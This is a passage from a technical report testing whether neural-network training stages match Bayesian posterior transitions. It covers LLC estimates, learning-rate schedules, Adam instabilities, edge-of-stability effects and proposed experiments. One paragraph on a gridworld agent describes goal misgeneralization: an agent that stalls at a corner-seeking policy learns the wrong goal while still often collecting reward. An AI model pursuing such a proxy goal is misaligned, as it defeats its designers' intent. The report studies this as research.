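The study proves that this posterior obeys the same free energy formula, with regret in place of loss. The proof assumes that no episode can beat the optimal return from its starting position, which holds when each move has only one possible outcome and the network can represent an optimal policy. At suboptimal local minima, the proof also needs a condition on the variance that one has to check case by case. The intermediate policies are suboptimal, so this condition matters for them.

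With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, training typically passed through three plateaus.

| Policy | Behavior | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The averages come from 25 networks. Regret dropped and the LLC jumped at each change of policy. The researchers chose the settings that produced the highest share of runs with both transitions, so the results don't show how common that pattern is.

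At γ = 0.99, with α = 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped policy 2b and went straight from 1 to 3. The free energy formula allows for this, since the posterior never favors an intermediate policy that adds too much complexity for the regret it removes. With γ closer to 1, wasted steps reduce the return less, so moving from policy 1 to 2b improves it less. But a smaller improvement also weakens the gradient towards 2b, so an explanation based on gradient descent alone would probably predict the same skip. The grid has only 14,520 states, so one could compute the regret exactly and check whether the posterior stops favoring 2b at the same settings where the agents skip it.

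Sample size has even less literal meaning for the reinforcement-learning agent than for the language model. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the regret differences by ten, which reduces the critical number of episodes roughly tenfold. This happens because the principle that turns regret into probabilities doesn't fix the units of regret.

The study also draws a conclusion for AI alignment. If the designer wants the mouse to seek cheese, an agent stopped at policy 2b has learned the wrong goal, even though it often gets the reward. A posterior based on too few episodes can give such a policy more weight because it is simpler. Whether training leads to it for the same reason depends on the unproved link between SGD and the posterior.

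### Is rising complexity specific evidence?

In both cases, the network's performance improved and its estimated complexity rose. The Bayesian theory predicts this, but so does nearly every other account of learning. Noiseless gradient descent on a linear network gives the same result, and so would any network that learned frequent patterns before rare ones.

The order from simple to complex also seems to be very general in language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models' predictions with simple word statistics throughout training. The predictions first depend strongly on how common each word is, and at the peak, simple regressions explain 86% to 98% of the variance in the predicted log-probabilities. The predictions then depend less on word frequency and more on the frequencies of five-word sequences.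 A pattern this consistent would probably appear whatever the right theory of training is, so finding it in one more network barely favors the Bayesian account over other theories.

The stages in which the LLC falls are more useful for distinguishing between theories. The LLC fell in LM3, and between steps 400 and 900 in a one-layer version of the language model. In the gridworld, it drifted down late in policy 3 while the behavior stayed the same. In the regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained alongside the language model, it fell by 12.3 and then 44.1 in successive stages. They say that current theories of network development don't account for such stages, and point out that a posterior should not have concentrated around the more complex of two equally good solutions in the first place. A training run, however, could have reached the more complex solution first and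 then drifted to the simpler one, much as the noisy particle does in the two-parameter models.

LM3 is a direct problem for the antecedent claim because the loss fell as well. If the estimates are right, the stage is a counterexample unless the constant terms supply a Bayesian antecedent. The drop of 1.57 is small and the estimator is crude, so LM3 doesn't refute the claim. To settle the question, one would have to sample the posterior at several sample sizes, starting from the networks at both ends of the stage.

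## Learning rate, warmup and optimizer state as causes of apparent stages

A training recipe sets the learning rate and its schedule, the optimizer, the batch size and the initial weights. None of these enter the posterior, so changing them doesn't change any critical sample size. Weight decay, which is also part of the recipe, is an exception because it acts like a prior. Changing the recipe can still create, shift or smooth out a sudden drop in the loss. Before linking a stage to a Bayesian transition, one has to check that the recipe didn't cause it, usually by retraining the network with one setting changed.

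### Learning-rate decay as cooling

Many training schedules cut the learning rate sharply at a few fixed points, and the loss often drops steeply at each cut. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, traced these drops to reduced gradient noise. They trained an image classifier on 50,000 small photographs with three schedules. One divided the learning rate by five at each scheduled change, another kept the rate constant and multiplied the batch size by five, and the third increased the batch size at the first change and cut the rate at the later ones. Plotted against epochs, the three training-loss curves were almost identical, with marked drops at the first two changes. The drops therefore did not depend on lowering the learning rate, since one run kept it constant.

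This fits the sampling picture, in which the learning rate and batch size set an equivalent sample size. Cutting the learning rate fivefold multiplies that size by five with the same dataset. The loss then falls even if the posterior stays concentrated in the same phase. Near a quadratic minimum in d dimensions, a posterior on n examples has an average loss d/(2n) above the minimum, so the average loss falls as n grows.

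Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, measured this effect in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They held the learning rate at 0.0006 until step 9,000, then lowered it over the last 1,000 steps to a final value that differed between runs. Except at the smallest final rates, the validation loss was

3.145 + 110 × (final learning rate).

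Noise therefore adds 0.066 to the loss at a learning rate of 0.0006, and ending at a rate of 0.0001 removes 0.055 of that. Liu and colleagues infer from the slope that the noise acts in about 5 million directions, or 4% of the parameters. A posterior with the same excess loss in that many directions would be based on about 38 million tokens at the higher rate and 230 million at the lower one (this report's calculation). The run had processed more than 4 billion tokens by then.

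The fall in loss after a sudden cut in the learning rate can look like a jump because steep directions settle quickly. At the new rate η, the excess loss in a direction with curvature a decays as exp(−2aηt), where t is the number of steps since the cut. If aη is 0.01, the time constant is 50 steps, and the decay is hardly visible on a plot of 10,000 steps.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* that the drop in loss after the learning rate is lowered reveals progress the network made earlier. They picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. At a high learning rate, the run bounces between the sides as it moves along the valley, so the measured loss stays high. Lowering the rate lets the run settle to the floor, and the loss falls. On this account, the schedule determines when the loss drops, although the learning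 behind the drop happened gradually.

Cutting the learning rate too abruptly can also leave the run out of equilibrium. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained language models with 111 million parameters and cut the rate to 0.1% of its maximum after 90% of training. The final loss was lower than with a constant rate, but much higher than with a gradual decay. At a thousandth of the maximum rate, the parameters barely move along shallow directions of the loss in the remaining steps.

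A learning rate cut can lower the loss and raise the estimated LLC, a pattern that researchers take as a sign of a Bayesian transition. With the small language model's nβ of 21.7, a drop of 0.055 in the checkpoint's loss would raise the estimate by 1.2 if the sampling chains still reached the same loss. That is two-thirds of the rise in that model's last stage, although the true λ would not have changed.

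Curvature may add to this. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes the loss sharper. The estimator's pull towards the checkpoint reduces the contribution of directions with low curvature, so a direction contributes more as its curvature rises. By an original calculation, a direction with curvature h contributes half of nβh/(nβh + γ), where γ is the strength of the pull. If nβh equals γ, the direction contributes 0.25, and if its curvature then quadruples, it contributes 0.4.

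The simplest control is to train at a constant learning rate, which removes any drop caused by the schedule. Another is to raise the rate again after the drop. If the run has only settled in its valley, its loss should soon return to the old level, but if it has moved to another phase, it may stay there. A third is to measure the loss along the straight line between checkpoints from before and after the drop. Wen and colleagues found that the loss fell smoothly along such lines during the decay phase. A rise partway along the line would point to a barrier. The absence of a rise is weaker evidence against a phase change, because a run can also change phase by leaving a saddle, without its loss increasing.

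### Warmup and the edge of stability

Warmup raises the learning rate from near zero over the first part of training, which delays everything that happens during it. When a run leaves a saddle depends roughly on the sum of the learning rates so far. The first t steps of a linear warmup lasting W steps add up to t²/(2W) steps at the full rate. With W = 50,000, a plateau that would last 1,000 steps at the full rate lasts 10,000, and one that would last 4,000 steps lasts 20,000. Warmup reduces the ratio of the two plateau lengths from 4 to 2, which matters for any test of how the timing scales. Retraining with a warmup half as long shows whether the timing of an event depends on the schedule.

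After warmup, curvature limits the step size, as it did in the sharp valley of the one-parameter model. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that in full-batch training, the largest curvature tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit, 2 divided by the learning rate, and then hovers there. The loss then goes up and down in the short run but still falls over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability.

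Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the edge of stability at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 language-model training runs, with up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected it for negative curvature and simulated training at several learning rates. A run is at the edge if the simulation diverges at a rate just above the real one. In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Most runs were at the edge for much of training, but left it after a large enough cut in the learning rate. With a very high peak rate of 0.04, the real rate was about ten times the estimated limit, and the final loss was higher.

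At the edge of stability, a run's curvature depends on its learning rate, so comparing the geometry of two stages is safe only if both have the same rate. The stability limit also slows learning in shallow directions, even without a saddle. If one direction has a thousandth of the curvature of the sharpest, each step at the limit removes at most 0.2% of the error along it, and the error takes about 500 steps to fall by a factor of e.

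A loss spike followed by a recovery can also look like a stage. *Taming Curvature* (2026) finds that loss spikes in large transformers coincide with spikes in curvature, measured after accounting for the optimizer's rescaling of each parameter. Two smaller studies suggest that such spikes can have little to do with learning. *Edge Flow* (2026), which models training at the edge of stability in continuous time, found that dividing each step into smaller ones suppressed the spike at the onset in a small three-layer network. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) studies a model with one relevant and one irrelevant feature, in which the irrelevant feature caused the spikes and barely affected how fast the loss fell.

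Training again at half the learning rate distinguishes a plateau near a saddle from a spike at the edge of stability. The plateau should last about twice as many steps. The spike should occur where the curvature is twice as high, or disappear if the curvature never gets that high.

### Adam's running averages

Adam, the optimizer used for most transformer results, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). Each step is proportional to m/(√v + ε), where the small constant ε keeps the denominator away from zero. The averages store information about recent gradients, which a posterior over the parameters doesn't include.

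*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) shows that this memory can make training unstable even on the one-parameter loss θ²/2, which has a single minimum. Each step multiplies θ by 1 − η/√v, and the run goes through a cycle.

1. While √v is above η/2, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and the loss falls.
2. Small gradients enter the average, so v decays.
3. When √v drops below η/2, the factor passes −1 and θ grows exponentially, swinging from side to side.
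4. The growing gradients raise v until √v is above η/2 again, and the loss falls.

The optimizer's settings determine how long the calm period before the instability lasts. With the usual decay factor of 0.999 for v, √v needs at least 1,386 steps to halve. If √v starts at 100 times the threshold, the instability can't begin for at least 9,200 steps (this report's calculation). The paper also proves that lowering the learning rate as a power of time slower than 1/t doesn't prevent the instability when the decay factor for v is close enough to 1.

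Late in training, the effects of the optimizer can be hard to separate from grokking. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022) described repeated instabilities under Adam after a network had fitted its training data. Networks trained with a smaller ε had more instabilities and grokked earlier, and networks without instabilities didn't grok. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) traces the instabilities to low numerical precision in runs without weight decay. Raising ε to 10⁻⁶ made them rarer, and raising it to 10⁻⁵ eliminated them. Prieto and colleagues point out that the instabilities are not necessary for grokking, citing Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition.

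A disturbance from the optimizer can trigger a real transition between phases. A trapped network might jump because Adam became unstable, then settle in a region that already had higher posterior probability. The instability would explain when the network jumped, and the free energies might still explain where it settled.

One can test whether Adam's running averages, m and v, caused an apparent stage by restarting from a checkpoint shortly before it with both set to zero. If they caused it, the stage should move or vanish. The reset also disturbs training, because Adam's first step afterward moves every parameter by about the full learning rate. A short warmup after the restart reduces this disturbance, and a second restart that keeps m and v gives a baseline. Raising Adam's ε is an easier check.

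### Plateaus under two optimizers

Changing the optimizer can also change how long a plateau lasts, as it did with natural gradient descent in soft committee machines. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) examined this for attention in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Their networks receive T vectors of dimension d, only one of which is relevant, and must learn both which vector to attend to and what to do with it. Attention is spread evenly at the start, so the signal from the relevant vector is weak and the loss hardly changes. In a simplified model under noiseless gradient descent, the plateau lengthens roughly as T√d, but in two-layer transformers trained with Adam at a constant learning rate, it lengthened as T^0.80 · d^1.29.

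Replacing Adam with SGD made the plateaus much longer and more dependent on task difficulty. This is a problem for the claim that training time can stand in for sample size, even with a separate conversion factor for each optimizer, because the ratio between two tasks' critical sample sizes doesn't depend on the optimizer.

Some plateaus occur with more than one optimizer. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained one-layer transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence, modulo 17. They used fresh data at every step, a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The loss plateaued and then dropped under both Adam and SGD. Between steps 50 and 150 it barely fell, but the share of attention on the correct positions was already rising. Multiplying the attention at those positions by ten ended the plateau sooner. There was no significant plateau when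 training started with the attention weights of a trained network, but starting with its feedforward weights made little difference.

A schedule, weight decay or Adam's optimizer state can't explain this plateau. It seems to come from the slow learning of attention, which is a property of gradient descent on this architecture. The experiment has no posterior samples, so it can't show whether the posterior also passes through the partial solution that the network uses during the plateau.

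### Batch size, starting weights and weight decay

Batch size affects both noise and stability. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, training spent more of the run at the edge of stability with batches of 512 and 1,024 than with 256. With 256, it stayed stable at every tested learning rate after the early phase. Changing only the batch size can therefore add or remove edge-of-stability effects. Batch size also affects when abilities appear. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) fits the onset of induction heads with a power law in batch size and context length, which held across three random seeds with narrow confidence intervals.

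One useful test is to change the learning rate and batch size by the same factor. This keeps the equivalent sample size fixed, so an event that depends on temperature should stay at the same epoch. Another is to change the batch size alone, with fresh data, to see whether an event happens after a fixed number of examples or a fixed number of updates. Only a fixed number of examples would fit a Bayesian explanation of the timing.

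The scale of the starting weights can also lengthen or remove a plateau. In the linear network with modes of strength 0.4 and 0.1, raising the starting product of the weights from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ cuts the learning times from 16.1 and 57.6 to 7.5 and 23.0 (calculated from the formula of Saxe and colleagues) but doesn't change the critical sample sizes. Retraining from several starting scales reveals this effect.

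Weight decay needs a different kind of control because the prior that matches it depends on the sample size. A fixed decay strength μ on the average loss corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nμ). If n grows during training, the matching prior narrows, so the target distribution would change even for a Bayesian learner. Training without weight decay avoids this. Otherwise, the comparison posterior should use the prior that matches the decay at each n.

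### Time axes, thresholds and seeds

A logarithmic time axis can make smooth learning look like a plateau followed by a drop. Suppose the loss decays exponentially from the first step, with a time constant of 1,000 steps. On a linear axis, it falls fastest at the start and has no initial plateau. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100,000 steps, the curve is almost flat up to step 100, makes 80% of its fall between steps 105 and 2,300, and then flattens again. Plotting the same data on both axes shows whether the logarithmic scale created the apparent plateau.

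Thresholds can also make smooth learning look abrupt. If a network's accuracy on each token rises smoothly from 50% to 95%, its chance of getting a ten-token answer entirely right goes from 0.1% to 60%. Even plain accuracy can mislead. On a task where the network had only to repeat its first input, Gopalani and Hu saw a short plateau in accuracy but none in the loss. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) counts a task as learned when accuracy stays at 50% or more for three checkpoints. Varying this threshold from 30% to 70% changed which easy tasks seemed to have an early warning sign in the network's internal representations. For the hard tasks, the sign always appeared before the task counted as learned.

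Some jumps in ability are not caused by the choice of metric. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) found that networks of the same size often fall into two groups depending on the random seed, where some solve a task and others fail. The split remained under a continuous loss. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to training time, using language models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly, at random times, when a model learned the attention pattern that a task needs.

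Averaging runs that jump at different steps gives a smooth curve, while a single run doesn't show how much the timing of the jump could vary. In the study of acquisition thresholds, the step at which a network learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps across three seeds, although networks always learned easy tasks before hard ones.

A split across seeds is compatible with a Bayesian account, because samples from a posterior also split between two phases near the critical sample size. The formula also gives the range of sample sizes over which the split should occur. In the first example of this report, where the critical sample size is 1,457, the more accurate phase goes from 10% to 90% of the two phases' probability between n ≈ 1,200 and n ≈ 1,710. If runs are still split between the phases after a tenfold increase in data, something other than the posterior is keeping some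 of them in the less accurate phase.

### Which reported stages are exposed

The table lists the main case studies whose training settings are known, with the confound that threatens each one most.

| Case | Relevant settings | Main exposure | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues | SGD, learning rate 0.005, chosen starting points | Starting weights | Random starts, several rates |
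| Grokking without weight decay | Adam, accuracy as the measure | ε, rounding, thresholds | Larger ε, 64-bit arithmetic, test loss |
| Regression transformers, Carroll and colleagues | Adam, warmup for 50,000 of 150,000 steps, one seed | Warmup, seed | Constant rate, several seeds |
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | AdamW, constant rate 0.001, five seeds | Logarithmic time, Adam's memory | Linear time, optimizer reset |
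| Regression transformer, Hoogland and colleagues | Adam, rate rising to step 250,000 and then falling, five seeds | Schedule | Constant rate |

Warmup affects almost all the timing evidence on transient ridge, since the networks turned away from ridge while the learning rate was still rising. The recorded step jumps from 3,300 at M = 46 to 9,200 at M = 64, then falls slightly between M = 256 and M = 362, and with only one seed, nobody can say how much of this is chance. Carroll and colleagues also found noticeably different principal-component curves when they spaced checkpoints evenly in time rather than in log time. The evidence for the detour itself is stronger, because the detour also appears in the loss on new tasks.

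The learning rate schedule is the biggest concern for the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues. Its first three stages end at steps 1,000, 40,000 and 126,000, all while the learning rate was still rising. The LLC fell in the third and fourth stages. The learning rate grew more than fivefold between the start of the third stage and the peak of the schedule, which lowers the highest curvature at which training is stable by the same factor. This could push the network towards flatter regions and lower the estimated LLC without any preference for simpler solutions. These falls in the LLC were among the few observations that could distinguish between the theories, so repeating the experiment at a constant learning rate would be valuable.

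The language model was trained at a constant learning rate, so a schedule can't have caused its stages, including LM3, in which the LLC also fell. Weight decay is too weak to explain much of LM3, since at these settings it shrinks an unused weight by only about 10% over the stage's 2,000 steps. Adam's state could explain the boundary at step 900, which appears at the same step in the one-layer and two-layer models. In both, Adam averages squared gradients over about 1,000 steps. The common cause may well be the word-pair statistics of the data, but a run with a shorter averaging window would test whether Adam is responsible.

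The method for finding the boundaries also depends on the time axis, because it measures the slope against log time. This slope equals the slope per step multiplied by the step number. If the LLC rises by 0.0001 per step, the measured slope is 0.09 at step 900 and 1.7 at step 17,000, so with a fixed tolerance the method finds plateaus more easily early in training.

The stages in the toy model of superposition are the hardest to dismiss as artifacts, because each plateau has the loss of a known polygon, and no schedule or plotting choice would produce that match. The absence of a transition to the 6-gon is less certain, since a higher learning rate or a different batch size might cause more of the runs that stayed where they started to move.

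## Experiments that would test the correspondence in large networks

Controls on the training recipe can show that a stage is real, but a real stage may still have no counterpart in the posterior. Testing for a counterpart requires varying the sample size, sampling the posterior, or changing which solutions are available to the network. The table lists five such experiments for a network the size of Hoogland and colleagues' small language model (about 3 million parameters). The compute figures are this report's own estimates, in units of one full training run. A sampling chain with as many steps as a training run counts as one run.

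| Design | What varies | What to measure | Result that would count against the hypothesis | Cost in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset-size sweep | Dataset size, doubling from 100 to 100 million tokens | Which checkpoint of one long run each converged network most resembles | The matching checkpoints don't get later as n grows | 105 (21 sizes, 5 seeds) |
| Posterior sampling | Sample size, and a starting checkpoint from before or after a stage | The phase in which the chains settle | Chains prefer the later phase at every n | 200 (4 stages, 2 starts, 5 sizes, 5 chains) |
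| Changing the gaps | Loss gap or LLC gap between two solutions | Time of the transition | The time doesn't shift, or shifts the wrong way | 16 to 300, as in published versions |
| Optimizer swaps | Optimizer and learning rate | Order and relative timing of the stages | Order or relative timing depends on the optimizer | 45 (3 optimizers, 3 rates, 5 seeds) |
| Reversed-order tasks | Scale of the inputs | Which part of the task the network learns first | The network follows the gradient order | 35 (10 long runs, 25 converged networks) |

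A few hundred runs are practical with small networks but not with a model that has billions of parameters. It would make sense to first find out which experimental designs give clear results in small networks, then use only those designs in larger ones.

### Converged networks at many sample sizes

The sweep involves training several networks on n examples until they stop changing and recording their predictions on a fixed set of test inputs. Each converged network is then matched to the checkpoint with the closest predictions from a long run on fresh data. If training time stands in for sample size, the matching checkpoint should come later as n grows. A stage that no converged network resembles would count against the clock claim but not against the antecedent claim, which doesn't require either phase to dominate the posterior.

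Networks trained to convergence on little data usually memorize it, and a memorizing network resembles no checkpoint of a run on fresh text. To approximate the posterior, training has to include noise and weight decay that match the posterior at that n. Stopping each run early also prevents memorization, but it makes the result depend on training time. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compares the test error of a network trained on a reused dataset with that of one trained for the same number of steps on fresh examples. As long as the two errors agree, the first network is in effect at a checkpoint of the second. Early-stopped networks could then match checkpoints of the long run simply because runs on smaller datasets stop sooner. Starting some runs from a late checkpoint would test for this, since the posterior at a given n doesn't depend on the starting point.

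*Phase Transitions in Attention* comes closest to this design. Its network has a single attention head that learns to copy the previous token, in sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 5. The researchers trained it with Adam on datasets of many sizes and sampled its posterior with SGLD. With softmax attention, the usual kind, the head jumped from attending equally to all tokens to copying at about 300 training sequences under both methods, as the theory predicted. With linear attention, the head made no use of the context at 20 sequences, attended to everything equally at 100, and from about 300 changed gradually to copying.

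The paper compares these stages with earlier findings that transformers trained on Markov chains first ignore the context, then use the frequencies of single tokens in it, and finally use the frequencies of token pairs. The order is the same, but the networks and tasks differ, and the paper doesn't match its converged networks to checkpoints from a single training run.

The agreement between Adam and SGLD also supports a match between training and a regularized loss more than it supports singular learning theory. The theory scales the weights and noise so that the posterior concentrates on its most probable attention pattern, and finding that pattern amounts to gradient descent with weight decay. The theory drops the log-determinant terms as negligible, but a λ log n term would probably appear in them.

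The paper's formulas suggest a better test, comparing how the two processes scale. For linear attention, lengthening the sequences from 25 to 100 tokens raises the sample size needed for attending equally by about a fifth and the sample size needed for copying about eightfold. The paper cites an analysis of gradient training in a simplified two-layer linear transformer, where the times of the corresponding stages grow in proportion to the length and to its square, which would be fourfold and sixteenfold here. The models differ, and the noise in the Bayesian theory increases with sequence length, so this mismatch is only suggestive. Measuring both kinds of scaling in one network would not require a conversion factor between steps and examples.

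Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, worked out the Bayesian half for a teacher network whose hidden units differ in importance. The ideal learner recovers unit i once

(n/d) · v_i² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold, where d is the number of inputs, v_i the unit's importance, Δ the noise variance and ε the learner's remaining error. As n grows, the learner picks up the units one by one, each in a jump, and Nguyen and Barbier say this mirrors what happens during SGD training.

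Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with Adam on datasets of many sizes, using a teacher with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units. The students' error fell with dataset size at nearly the predicted rate if their width was close to the number of learnable units. With 40,000 examples, a student as wide as the teacher did worse than a narrower one because it overfitted. The comparison uses total error, so it doesn't show whether Adam learned the same units as the ideal learner. They started their posterior sampler with the learnable units already set to the teacher's values, so the experiment can't show that a sampler would find them.

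*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) derives a theory of the posterior that roughly predicts the sample size at which two-layer networks start to learn features. The networks were trained with SGLD, which samples the posterior by design, so the test doesn't show whether the prediction holds under ordinary SGD.

### Varying dataset size and training time separately

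When every batch is fresh, the number of examples is proportional to the number of steps. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) uses this to argue that language models' loss may fall as a power law in dataset size because of training dynamics. Earlier theories attributed the power law to the best loss achievable on a given amount of data. One long run can't distinguish these explanations, but a grid of runs that varies dataset size and the number of steps separately can.

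Several studies of delayed generalization cover parts of such a grid and suggest that adding data doesn't have the same effect as training longer. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) trained networks on datasets of different sizes for up to 50,000 updates and found that they generalized fastest at an intermediate size. Its averages exclude runs that never reached the accuracy threshold, so a size can look fast if one run happened to generalize early and the others never did. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), GPT-2-like models trained for the same number of steps began to generalize later on a larger dataset than on a smaller one. The smaller dataset was also denser, which may matter more than its size.

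*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) fits laws that predict how long networks take to memorize and to generalize in modular arithmetic, given the dataset and model size. Across ten primes, networks began to grok consistently at roughly the model size where the two times were equal. The laws gave qualitatively correct predictions for new sizes, but they needed recalibrating for each training protocol. Critical sample sizes shouldn't need recalibrating unless the protocols differ in weight decay.

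### Sampling from both ends of a stage

A more direct test is to start posterior sampling chains from checkpoints before and after a stage, at sample sizes n below and above the predicted critical one. Chains that start in the earlier phase should move to the later one above the critical size, and chains that start in the later phase should move to the earlier one below it. The claim that the training transition has a Bayesian antecedent depends on the second result, because it requires the earlier phase to have had more posterior mass at some n. If chains from both checkpoints settled in the later phase at every n, the transition would have no Bayesian antecedent.

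Ungrokking is a version of the backward test that uses an optimizer instead of a sampler. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes it in a review of work on critical data sizes, along with semi-grokking, in which networks trained on too little data generalize only partly. An optimizer can get trapped, though, so these experiments don't locate the posterior's threshold.

Samplers can also get trapped, as they did in the toy model of superposition, so a chain that stays in one phase may be in the preferred phase or stuck in another.

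*From Global to Local*, by Hitchcock and Hoogland, tests how well samplers explore the surroundings of a single minimum. Research on sampling neural networks has studied this far less than whether samplers visit enough different minima. The benchmark uses deep linear networks, whose LLCs can be calculated exactly. At the most degenerate solutions, the networks had from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. At more typical solutions they had at most about 10,000, because calculating the true LLC for larger networks took too much computation. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared plain SGLD with two versions that rescale each parameter's step, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, and with two other samplers, SGHMC and SGNHT.

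All five samplers estimated the LLC accurately on average at some step size, but at the step sizes where plain SGLD did so, a significant fraction of its chains diverged. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked solutions in the correct order. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version because it fails visibly when the steps are too large, while the Adam version gets worse gradually. In a four-layer language model whose true LLC is unknown, the RMSProp version gave consistent estimates over training, but plain SGLD didn't.

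A sampler that does well on this benchmark may still fail across a training stage, where its chains have to move between phases and no proof guarantees that they will. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates the assumptions behind the standard convergence results. Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy found in other networks, so good results on them may not carry over.

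One could instead compare the free energies of two phases without any chain crossing between them. Give each phase a Gaussian prior centered on its checkpoint, and let ⟨L⟩_s be the average loss of a local chain at sample size s. The free energy at sample size n is then

F(n) = ∫₀ⁿ ⟨L⟩_s ds.

This is thermodynamic integration, a standard method in physics. It needs only local chains, and it includes the constant terms that the asymptotic formula leaves out. But the Gaussian cuts off flat directions, so one has to check that the difference between the phases stops changing as the Gaussian widens. If the Gaussian is too wide, the chains leave their phase at small s.

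### An error budget for the critical sample size

The predicted critical sample size is only as accurate as the measurements used to compute it. For a loss gap of 0.01 and an LLC gap of 10, with equal constants, the predicted size is about 9,100. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Range of the critical sample size |
|---|---|---|
| LLC gap | 10 ± 2 | 7,100 to 11,200 |
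| Loss gap | 0.01 ± 0.001 | 8,200 to 10,300 |
| Constant terms | ± 10 | 8,000 to 10,200 |
| Constant terms | ± 50 | 3,000 to 14,600 |
| Chance differences between datasets | One standard deviation | 7,600 to 10,600 |

The last row assumes that the better solution gives the true probabilities, which makes the variance of the log-likelihood difference about twice its mean. Averaging over ten datasets would reduce this error by a factor of about three. The switch in the posterior is much sharper than any prediction of it could be, since the later phase goes from 10% to 90% of the two phases' combined probability within about 500 examples.

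The constants pose the greatest risk to these experiments. Under a standard normal prior, the prior alone makes the constants of two solutions differ by 50 if the squared weights of one sum to 100 more than those of the other, which is a tiny difference per weight in a network with millions of weights. Even in the toy model of superposition, Chen and colleagues could calculate only the prior's contribution to the constants.

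An error of only 2 in the LLC gap is also optimistic for a large network. If both phases have an LLC of about 1,000, keeping the error that small requires each estimate to be accurate to about 0.1%, unless the errors cancel. The benchmark suggests they won't, because plain SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions but not at more typical ones, and the RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it at the typical ones. Either bias would probably overstate both the gap between a simple phase and a complex one and the predicted critical sample size.

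Testing the order of two transitions is therefore better than testing the exact position of one. With errors of this size, a pair is useful if the predicted critical sample sizes differ by a factor of three or more.

### Changing the loss gap or the complexity gap

In the example, either halving the loss gap or doubling the LLC gap moves the critical sample size from 9,100 to about 19,800, because only the ratio of the gaps matters when the constants are negligible. An experimenter could make each change separately and check whether both delay the transition by the same factor. Changing the LLC gap is more informative, because a smaller loss gap usually also means a weaker gradient, which would delay training under almost any theory.

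Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, have come closest to this. They retrained the 3-million-parameter language model with weights of 0, 1, 2 and 4 on the tokens most closely tied to induction heads, training four models at each weight. At weight 0, almost no induction heads formed. At weight 4, the heads formed sooner, and the models often had three of them instead of one or two. The experiment doesn't separate the theories, because reweighting tokens changes both the loss gap and the gradients.

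In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet manipulated the LLC. They trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in a wrong order, so a network could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. When the two solutions have equal loss, the posterior should give more probability to the one with the lower LLC. They estimated how extra weight on each training string would change each solution's LLC, then made new training sets with more of the strings that should raise the LLC of one solution. For each set, they trained 100 networks and tested them on the omitted strings, which only a network that checks nesting gets right.

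| Training data | Effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Extra strings meant to make nesting more complex | Rose for networks that check nesting, hardly changed for those that count | 0.004 |
| Extra strings meant to make counting more complex | Fell for both, most for networks that check nesting | 0.497 |

Both sets moved the networks in the intended direction, which is good evidence that these measurements can guide training. But the LLC prediction failed for the second set, and Wang and Murfet suggest that their linear approximation doesn't hold for changes this large.

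The mixed results on the original data are hard to reconcile with sampling from a posterior. With equal losses and constants, the posterior odds between two solutions are n raised to the power of the LLC gap, so at n = 10,000 a gap of 1 gives odds of 10,000 to 1. Some networks counted and others checked nesting, so either the gap was much smaller than 1, the constants happened to offset it, or training wasn't sampling the posterior. Repeating the experiment at several dataset sizes would help distinguish these explanations, because the posterior odds should become more extreme as n grows. The experiment measured which solution networks reached but not when they switched, so nobody has yet tested the predicted shift in transition time.

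Lakkapragada's grokking experiment, which correlated free energy differences with delays, shows why it is better to set those differences than to wait for them to vary. The experiment took more than seven days of continuous CPU time, and most of the networks were unusable because they never grokked. Each run had 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, which also limited how precisely the delay could be measured.

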